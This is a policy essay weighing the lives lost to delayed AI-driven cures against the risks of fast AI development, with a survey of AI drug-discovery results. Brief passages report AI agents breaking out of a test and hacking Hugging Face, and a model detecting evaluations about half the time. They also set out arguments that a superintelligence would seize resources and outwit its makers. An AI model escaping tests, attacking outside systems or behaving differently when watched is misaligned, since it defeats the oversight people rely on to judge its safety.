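In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei argues that regulators are unprepared for AI, which he expects to produce many more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects. Drugs take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, partly because agencies assume that most will not work. He asks agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of a drug's dose or toxicity in place of some experiments. He also wants them to prepare to use existing data in place of some of a trial's comparison patients, and to consider more flexible ways to approve treatments that work unusually well. He wants to make these changes without letting in "snake-oil drugs".

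Teslo was responding to Amodei's earlier remark, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Doctors still have to recruit patients and wait for the drug's effects and side effects to appear. Even if researchers are almost certain that a drug extends life by two months, they need just as many patients to demonstrate it.

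Her argument is strong on certainty but weaker on the size of a drug's effect, which is what Amodei relies on. For example, a cancer might kill half of patients within a year on the standard drug. If a new drug cut the death rate by a fifth, a trial of 1,000 patients who all started together would take about 19 months to record the 630 deaths it needs. If the new drug halved the death rate, a trial of 200 patients would record the 65 deaths it needs in about nine months. A much better drug can therefore be tested in a smaller and shorter trial.

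Amodei's argument is weaker for slower diseases. Suppose 1% of untreated people develop a disease each year and a drug halves that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 2,900 people for three years to see 65 cases, and for longer if the drug took years to start working. A drug that cut the rate by only a fifth would need about eight times as much follow-up. A large effect therefore saves a lot of follow-up, but it does not bring the trial down to a year.

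Safety testing also limits how small a trial can be. However well a drug works, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000. *The Roadmap Forward*, a companion to Javorsky's essay, acknowledges that shorter trials are worse at finding rare harms and that no approval system fully solves this.

Teslo wants more small, early trials in people. She distinguishes trials that confirm whether a drug works from trials that teach researchers how a drug and a disease behave. Today's AI systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals, so they need results from the second kind of trial before anyone could trust their predictions. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that the Australian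 process is about twice as fast as the one in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plan.

Amodei and Teslo both want less delay and better endpoints, but they disagree about how much testing researchers can skip. If agencies let simulations replace early human trials too soon, researchers would lose the data that could make the simulations reliable.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), by the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi, offers a sensible rule for choosing between them, which is that the FDA should name the uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve. A near copy of an approved biological drug may need no new trial of whether it works, since laboratory tests can show that it matches the original. An Alzheimer's drug with an untested target needs such a trial, even if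 a model predicts with high confidence that the drug will work. The rule would excuse the boldest uses of AI from the fewest studies, at least until some of AI's predictions had proved correct in patients.

### How the optimists reply

Supporters of Amodei's view can accept most of these limits and still expect AI to speed up medicine. If experiments are slow and expensive, choosing the right ones matters more. Kazimi thinks AI may do more good by helping teams drop weak candidates early than by speeding up discovery.

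AI could also help researchers choose the right patients. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The death rate across all patients falls by only about 15%, and a trial needs roughly 1,190 deaths to detect that. If a blood test could identify the 30% beforehand, a trial of only those patients would need 65 deaths, though doctors would have to screen more than three people for each one they enrolled. Javorsky complains that a drug like this can fail today and never reach the people it would help. AI is good at finding the kind of pattern that separates these patients from the rest, provided researchers have measured enough patients.

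Laboratory work can also speed up. McCarty points to a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, compared with about 20 for *E. coli*, so experiments that depend on growing bacteria could finish sooner. Human cells, however, divide only about once a day. Robots could run more experiments at once, but they are still bad at noticing the unexpected. The biologist Sam Rodriques spent six months on one failing project before his team discovered that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. Kimmel, the head of NewLimit, told Transformer that no machine yet matches the human hand. He thinks superintelligence might improve the robots, but someone would also have to develop the hardware.

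The most valuable reply concerns surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that could replace years of waiting if they are reliable. AI could search large collections of medical data for such signs, but the data has to come from people who have gone through the disease. *The Roadmap Forward* estimates that validating a surrogate takes at least one full cycle of the disease in people. Some of that waiting has already been done, because UK Biobank, a British research project, has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. AI can search their early samples for signs of the illnesses they later developed.

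A marker that predicts disease can still mislead in a trial, because a drug may improve the marker without helping the patient. Researchers have to show across several treatments that changes in the marker bring changes in patients' health. For bone density in osteoporosis, the science and the trials already existed, but it still took 12 years to get the measure accepted as an endpoint. Teslo blames the delay on data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque approval process. Ageing has no such set of past trials, so the first drugs to slow it would probably need long trials, which later drugs could avoid if a surrogate marker were accepted.

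## The case that delay costs lives and that safety debates leave this out

If powerful AI would bring cures sooner, then postponing it would mean that some people die who could have lived. Supporters of fast development present this as a moral argument for speed, and some accuse people who worry about AI's dangers of leaving it out. The argument runs as follows:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing.
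2. Sufficiently advanced AI could lead to treatments that prevent many of these deaths.
3. If that AI arrives later, so do the treatments.
4. Each month of delay therefore costs the lives of people whom the treatments would have saved.
5. A debate that counts only the people AI might kill is therefore biased towards delay.

About 5.2 million people die each month. If treatments would arrive in 2036 and a delay pushes them back by a month, the delay's victims are the people who die during that extra month, since those who die before 2036 would die either way. Long clinical trials do not by themselves weaken the argument, because if a trial takes seven years whenever it starts, a drug discovered a month late reaches patients a month late. A delay in AI causes fewer deaths when something else determines when treatments arrive. If factories could not make the drug until 2037 anyway, discovering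 it a few months sooner would save nobody.

If the premises hold, people will die because of a delay, and anyone who proposes one should explain what it would achieve. The premises do not settle whether a delay is worthwhile, because that also depends on how many people AI might kill. Matthew Barnett, who favours speeding AI up, accepts this. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, because he expects that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in that time. That figure looks too high, since 170,000 deaths a day from all causes comes to about 620 million in a decade.

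### From a fable about ageing to an accusation of murder

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made the argument about ageing long before anyone made it for AI companies. A dragon, which stands for ageing, demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver them on time, and goes to war against a tiger that has killed one farmer. His adviser on morality tells him that the shortness of life is a blessing. Engineers win support for a missile only after a small boy tells a public hearing that he wants his grandmother back. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late.

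Bostrom complains that people have grown so used to ageing that they no longer see it as urgent. He calculates that it kills about 70 people a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day, so if a cure took 25 years to find instead of 24, more people than live in Canada would die in the extra year. In later work he uses a figure of 170,000 a day, which covers deaths from every cause.

The king in the story also chooses to wait when the missile is ready a week early. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but he tells the engineers to check everything again because a miss would set the project back about four years. At 100,000 deaths a day, that delay would mean 146 million deaths, so waiting the week saves lives on balance if the checks cut the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point. The king could build another missile after a miss, but if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left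 to try again.

By 2023 people were making the argument about AI itself. When campaigners called for a moratorium on AI development, a Twitter user named Josh Cason asked them to think of people with terminal illnesses, who could not wait. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who now doubts that AI will do much to speed up cancer treatment, took the objection seriously at the time. She wrote that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should think there was a good chance of one within years of the arrival of AI that could do researchers' work. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted AI development to slow down, because the world might not recover from a catastrophe.

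That October, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He called preventing the AI that would have saved these people "a form of murder" (quoted in TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end.

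The word "murder" goes well beyond the premises. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, have since argued over a milder version of the charge. One pointed out that a factory whose fumes give someone cancer has harmed that person, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure has not. Another replied that a government that bans the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The gunman comparison has some force against a legal ban, but it leaves out the regulator's reason, which is to protect other people from the operation. The dispute is about who is to blame for the deaths, and settling it would not change how many there are.

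Some recent versions of this argument don't make clear which AI a slowdown would hold back. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026), an opinion piece, responds to Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. It notes that by June the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. It also cites a finding that a quarter of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in a single month, and that reviewers judged 43% of this harm preventable. These are good reasons to keep using the devices, but slowing the development of the most powerful models need not remove devices such as heart-attack detectors from hospitals.

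Barnett responds that general-purpose AI would do far more for health than specialised systems such as AlphaFold. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed other industries to develop first, including one that could liquefy helium on a large scale.

A short pause might also become a long one. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. If so, many more people would die because of a pause than its planned length suggests. Katja Grace (2026), who wants the public to know more about the dangers of unchecked AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a very long stop is unlikely because people would not forget about something so valuable. Grace compares the worry to a person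 on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. Both views are guesses about how investors and governments would behave after a pause, which nobody has tried.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for several months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk but offers many more years of life if it succeeds. Some critics of the race to superintelligence compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because a healthy person who refuses to play can expect to go on living, whereas a patient who refuses the operation still has heart disease.

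Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. His analogy with surgery still leaves room for delay, because a patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon. He develops the analogy into a model that counts only the interests of people alive now. In that model, accepting a high risk of catastrophe is often the better choice.

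The surgery analogy fits people who are very old or gravely ill much better than it fits most others, because they resemble a patient with months to live. Bostrom's own estimate is that the average person alive today has 40 more years, which leaves time to wait several years for a better surgeon. Doctors also know roughly how often bypass surgery fails, whereas nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. And a patient can refuse surgery, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused.

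A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, besides long and healthy lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The commenter also thought Bostrom's analysis let a planner overrule the patient. Bostrom replied that one can study what would be good for a patient without taking away the patient's choice. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a slower pace, but added that concern for one's parents favours a faster one.

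In the working paper, Bostrom calls it clear that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls it only plausible. "Plausible" is the better word, because nobody knows how much superintelligence would lengthen lives. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he could well benefit from treatments for ageing, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

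### Whether safety writers ignore the benefits

One reader of Bostrom's paper wrote on LessWrong that it broke a taboo, because people there avoid admitting that a pause would deny medical progress to billions of living people. This criticism applies to people who never mention the benefits. But someone can count the people who would die waiting and still judge the risk from advanced AI to be worse. Someone can also think that the benefits will still come after a delay, but if a cure arrives ten years late, they have to account for the patients who died in those ten years.

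Some evidence suggests that safety debates do neglect AI's benefits. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not mention benefits, although a single sentence has little room for them. Piper wrote the same year that she had seen people argue for caution by asking why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys.

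In his 2024 essay, Amodei explained why he had said little about AI's benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, while the size of the risks depended on what people did. He also feared that an AI company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist, and he disliked the grandiose, science-fiction tone of much talk about the future. None of these reasons suggests that he thought the benefits were small. But the first holds only while development continues, because market forces could not deliver the benefits during a long, enforced pause.

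Researchers, however, have weighed the harm of delay for more than twenty years. Bostrom's paper lists earlier work, starting with his own 2003 comparison of slower technological progress with existential risk. In 2021 Binder modelled when to launch superintelligence if waiting is also dangerous. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones studied how long to run a risky AI that speeds up growth, and found that people should tolerate much more risk if it also lowers death rates. Bostrom notes that most of this work takes the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people. The charge that safety debates leave out the lives lost to delay is therefore partly right about the research too, since it has paid less attention to what people alive now would lose by waiting.

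Campaigners sometimes mention the benefits too. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. The statement began by saying that AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity, though it did not estimate how much of either would be lost under a ban. Andreessen gave no estimate either when he made his accusation of murder, and the figure of 170,000 deaths a day counts everyone who dies, whether or not AI could have saved them.

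Other advocates of caution have considered the benefits and believe the risks outweigh them. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. Even about 62 million deaths a year can look small beside the deaths of all eight billion people alive, provided that a delay would make that outcome less likely.

Emma Pierson, the AI professor with a high inherited risk of cancer, has more to lose from a delay than most people. She writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that surgeons removed her ovaries when she was 35. Amodei once mentored her, and they shared the dream of using AI to detect cancer. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, but she would cheer for more powerful systems if a cure were their only result. She worries about their other effects, which she thinks society is not ready for.

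### Unknown victims and uncertain cures

Nobody can name the people who would die because of a delay, which helps to explain why debates leave them out. Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, said that accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard". But not knowing who these people are is a poor reason to ignore them. Governments count the lives a seat-belt law will save without knowing whose they are.

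Harris and Javorsky put more weight on a different reply, that superintelligence may not produce the cures at all. Javorsky thinks waiting for it has victims too. She contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion, and says venture funding for new biotech ideas is at a ten-year low. Most investors in data centres probably would not have funded cancer research instead, which weakens the comparison.

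Doubt about the cures reduces the expected number of deaths from a delay but doesn't bring it to zero. If there were a one in five chance that powerful AI would prevent half of all deaths, a month's delay would still lead to about 520,000 more deaths on average. Barnett adds that it is hard to doubt the benefits while fearing extinction, because an AI able to kill everyone would have to be extremely capable, and could use the same abilities to cure ageing. He is right that both depend on very capable AI, but causing harm may require less capability than curing ageing, since someone designing a lethal virus does not have to run a clinical trial or avoid side effects.

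A cure saves lives only if it reaches patients. Jerusalem Demsas, who runs The Argument, is cautiously optimistic about AI and cancer, but in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026) she gives examples of people missing out on existing care. About two-thirds of people with hepatitis C do not get proper treatment, although the drugs cure nearly everyone who takes them. About a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or bowel cancer in 2021. Health services could prevent some of the resulting deaths without any new AI, and the argument against delay applies just as strongly to those deaths.

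## The case for a slower pace or for narrower AI

Advocates of caution give different answers to the objection that delay would let more patients die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so no patient would benefit from it. Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely if they slow down, and that AI would still lead to the cures. Javorsky thinks medicine should make better use of the AI it already has.

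### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how AI is trained. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing out its behaviour, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the model would do in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to have aims its makers never intended, and to take over resources that people need to survive. Developers can correct today's models after they misbehave, but they would get no second attempt with a system able to outwit everyone.

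Soares criticised a July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies wrote of realising AI's potential. He replied that AI also has the potential to wipe people out, and that this is much easier to achieve than a cure for ageing. His comments appear on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20% and others put it above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

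If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban would not sacrifice any of the lives that superintelligence is supposed to save, because nobody would survive to take the cures. But this argument holds only if disaster is nearly certain. If the risk were 10%, superintelligence might well produce the cures in the other 90% of cases, and supporters of a ban would have to justify the deaths of patients whom those cures could have saved. Many experts do not share Soares's near-certainty, as the lower estimates he mentions show.

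Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Hospitals could presumably keep the software they have, but new medical tools would be harder to allow. AlphaFold came out of research on better algorithms, so a strict ban would need exemptions for similar work. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has worked out how to build it safely, but few people who have cancer today would live to see that.

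A bill in the US Congress takes a similar approach. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in force. After the pause, cancer researchers could hope for better general models, up to the legal limit.

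### A slower climb

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was much more modest. Its signatories, 1,224 at first and 1,324 by Willison's later count, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, though they did not ask for one yet, because competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but one that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have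 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown in AI progress. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study existing models. He still expected AI to bring cures, and mentioned that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

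His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into a proposal for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block a model it judged too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more powerful one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

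Under these rules, cancer researchers could keep using every model already released and would get better ones somewhat later. If powerful AI is five generations of models away, waiting 60 to 90 days after each would delay it by 10 to 15 months, or less if companies did other necessary work while they waited. A drug that only powerful AI could discover would then reach patients about a year later.

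Fast AI development has not guaranteed researchers access to useful models. Pierson writes in The Atlantic that Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June with such tight limits on biology that it was less useful for cancer research than its predecessors. Within days, the company shut it down after a government security order. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspension lasted several weeks.

Amodei's plan has drawn criticism mainly from people who want it to go further. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could make risky development look safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that Anthropic will support strict rules,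 because the one federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams reports all three objections.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz criticizes the weakest point in Amodei's argument. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely, but he does not explain that belief. His claim that medicine would keep most of its benefits at a slower pace is more plausible than his claim that a year or two would be enough to make the technology safe.

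### Putting medicine first

For each obstacle to treating cancer, Javorsky asks whether a lack of intelligence is the cause and, if it is, whether today's AI could already solve the problem. She thinks current systems are useful for finding drugs, predicting which will be toxic and running trials more efficiently, and she wants investment to go to these uses. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* adds cutting medical bureaucracy to the list. Under her plan, a cancer laboratory would lose nothing it now has and would gain if investors moved money from data centres to biology, though she cannot make them do so.

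In a November 2026 column for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, proposes a government agreement under which the largest AI developers would commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. By one estimate he cites, less than 40% now goes to running models, and the rest goes to developing new ones. Evaluators whom the companies have already agreed to admit could check whether they meet the 75% commitment. Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, to cure cancer before Trump's term ends.

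A rule that raised the share of a company's computing power used to serve users from 40 to 75% would cut the share for development from 60 to 25%. Once the company's total computing power had grown 2.4 times, it would have as much for development as before, so the rule would delay new models only for as long as that growth took. The rule would not reserve any computing power for medicine either, because running a chatbot that writes advertisements for businesses would also count as serving users.

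Thayer's deadline for cancer, the end of Trump's term in January 2029, is harder to defend. It falls a little over two years after the column, and a Phase 2 trial alone usually takes longer than that. He thinks a lack of computation may now be holding back biomedical discovery, but more computation would not shorten the trials.

It is unclear whether narrow tools can deal with the most common diseases. Transformer explains that AI works best on single molecules, and that cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease are each caused by a fault in one molecule. But no single molecule explains most cancers, heart disease or Alzheimer's. A breast tumour, for example, sends chemical signals through the blood that prepare other organs for cancer cells before any have spread. A general system that combined genetics, scans and patient records might do better than a tool for single proteins, as Barnett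 expects.

A general system would need data that scientists have not yet collected. Jory Bell, who leads investment in AI-driven biology at the firm Playground Global, tends to favour companies that have found a way to produce a data set their field lacks. Producing such data would help both narrow and general AI, and it can begin before anyone settles how fast superintelligence should be developed.

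Better medicine from narrow AI would also mean fewer deaths while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom, who generally prefers fairly short delays, gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now (five years at the full rate plus 45 at a tenth of it equals 9.5). He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if general AI is still decades away, because new treatments take so long to get through trials and reach most of the world.

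### Where narrow AI ends

Much of the AI that scientists now use is general-purpose, unlike software for reading mammograms. Pierson's doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe their ideas in plain English and let AI do the rest. These models can write code for almost any purpose, including a cyberattack. A law that allowed only narrow AI would therefore take away some of the tools that Javorsky and Pierson value. Allowing any AI with a medical use, however, would restrict very little.

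One answer is to regulate models by what they can do, whatever their makers call them. The Future of Life Institute's petition covers only systems that surpass people at essentially everything, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. That leaves plenty of room for medical AI, since a system could surpass every biologist and remain legal as long as people were still better at enough other things. But it might also permit dangerous systems. A system with superhuman skill in biology alone could presumably help someone design a lethal virus.

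Amodei would set thresholds well below superintelligence and require stronger safeguards at each. Regulators would need tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, and those are becoming scarce. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that evaluators were testing it. The evaluators told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Narrow tools are easier to judge because they do little beyond their intended task. If a program only marks suspicious areas on a scan, evaluators don't have to check whether it is hiding its plans. This ease of evaluation may be the best practical reason to prefer narrow tools wherever they are good enough.

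### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Most people would have no say in whether a company launched a superintelligence, unlike patients who agree to a risky treatment. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. No ethics committee would let a doctor test a drug with that risk on people who had not consented, however good the drug might be. Hubinger's former colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", CBS News reported.

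Some people in the industry accept that companies should not set the pace of AI by themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wants democratic processes to set it, and notes that voters and lawmakers would first need to know much more about what the companies are training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's own company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. The 2025 statement against superintelligence, quoted in EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, requires public support as well as scientists' agreement.

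But consent is also a problem for supporters of a ban. Someone who will die within two years might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and a ban would take that chance away without their consent. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. If the decision required everyone's agreement, the world could neither build superintelligence nor ban it. Democracies usually settle such conflicts by majority vote, but a majority of Americans cannot consent for people in India or Nigeria.

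Pierson's willingness to wait matters because she belongs to a group that AI companies say they want to help. Her mother, who carries the same mutation, had breast cancer at 45. Pierson's reason, quoted in Transformer, is that society should not lose "the things that make cancer worth curing". Someone whose cancer has already spread might choose differently. Pierson also doubts that a cure is close, so she expects to give up less by waiting than an optimist would. But her choice shows that we can't assume patients want the fastest possible route to a cure.

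Opinion polls suggest that many Americans are uneasy, but they are a poor guide to what people would give up. Thayer cites a September poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, and another in which 63% believed it could destroy humanity. Rodriguez cites a figure that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Neither writer names the pollsters, so readers cannot check the questions or the samples.

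The Pew Research Center found that 16% of Americans expect AI to be good for society, 40% expect it to be bad, 31% expect equal amounts of both and 13% are unsure, according to Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). These figures measure what people expect from AI, and someone who expects it to be bad can still oppose a ban. To learn whether the public would accept the drawbacks of a delay, a pollster would have to ask, for example, whether people would wait five more years for a cancer cure in exchange for a stated reduction in the risk of extinction.

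### How a pause can misfire

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good by handing the lead to less careful developers. If the United States stopped and China did not, the most advanced systems would eventually come from companies that had never agreed to any of the safeguards. This is one of the reasons Amodei gives for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

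Supporters of a slowdown reply that the American and Chinese governments can change their minds, and that those two may be enough to begin with. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between them would bring many other countries along. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is much less than a shared limit on training. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, which would leave time to slow down before any rival caught up. His argument supports a delay of months, but a ban lasting decades would need China to take part.

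Computing power could also build up during a pause, because a ban on training would not by itself stop factories from making chips. If a company's computing power doubled every year, it could resume training after three years with eight times as much. Capabilities might then jump, and researchers would have missed the chance to find faults in the models in between. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid most of this by banning the computing infrastructure too. Amodei's plan avoids it by letting companies continue one model at a time. Thayer's rule carries more of this risk, because a company could switch all the computers that serve its users to training on the day the rule lapsed.

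A pause can also come too early to be useful. Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. Studying them to make later systems safe would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. By the same reasoning, a ban on development now might deprive researchers of the later models they most need to study. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can safely study a system that could kill them.

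The danger that matters most to patients is a permanent ban. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent, because he wants AI to eliminate disease and death. The 2025 statement requires expert consensus before the prohibition is lifted, but experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 2% to more than 90%, so they may not agree for decades. If the law expired after a fixed time, legislators would have to decide whether to renew it, with new evidence about the dangers and the cures. Amodei's waits of 60 to 90 days end automatically, so they are unlikely to become permanent, but they would do little to reassure anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

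## What AI has achieved in drugs and patients so far

The number of patients harmed by slower AI development would depend partly on how well AI's laboratory skill turns into treatments. By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November, lists no approval since. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill awaiting an FDA decision in early 2027, though the company that discovered it objects to calling it an AI drug.

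The lack of approvals proves little by itself, because few such drugs entered trials early enough to have been approved by now. A 2024 analysis found that AI had discovered only 67 of the 6,147 drugs then in clinical development, or about 1%, and had found the target for only 24. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that 75 drugs and vaccines from AI companies had entered trials. At the usual approval rate of about one in eight, about nine of them would eventually be approved, most of them close to a decade after their first trial. Laboratory results and the trials now under way are better evidence of whether AI helps.

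### Proteins that bind and ideas that wait

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job biologists usually give to specialised models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. At that rate, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

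Chai Discovery, a start-up with a specialised model, has reported a 16% success rate for antibodies designed from scratch. Chai and OpenAI used different targets and tests, so their figures cannot show which approach is better. But both results suggest that finding a protein that binds has become fairly easy. OpenAI's result also makes the distinction between narrow and general AI even less clear.

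AI can also look for patterns in old trials. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a Stanford project that used 37,000 AI agents to catalogue roughly 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. The agents found that drugs whose target was concentrated in one type of cell, and whose target's gene behaved like an on-off switch, were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs aimed at broader targets. This is a correlation in past data, and nobody has yet shown that choosing targets this way improves the odds of new drugs.

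The agents then proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with a protein called B7-H3. They used only information from before January 2025, and that August a company's treatment of the same kind received a special FDA designation for promising drugs. This is weaker evidence than the "independent validation" the Stanford team calls it, because companies were already testing antibody drugs against B7-H3 in lung cancer patients before 2025, so the agents could have found the idea in existing research. The team still has to test the agents' proposals in the laboratory.

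More ideas help only if someone can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

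This fits Javorsky's view that medicine is short of ways to test ideas. But a longer backlog doesn't mean that research has slowed, because a laboratory that runs as many experiments as before may learn more if it chooses them well from a longer list. The survey also covered scientists in general, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

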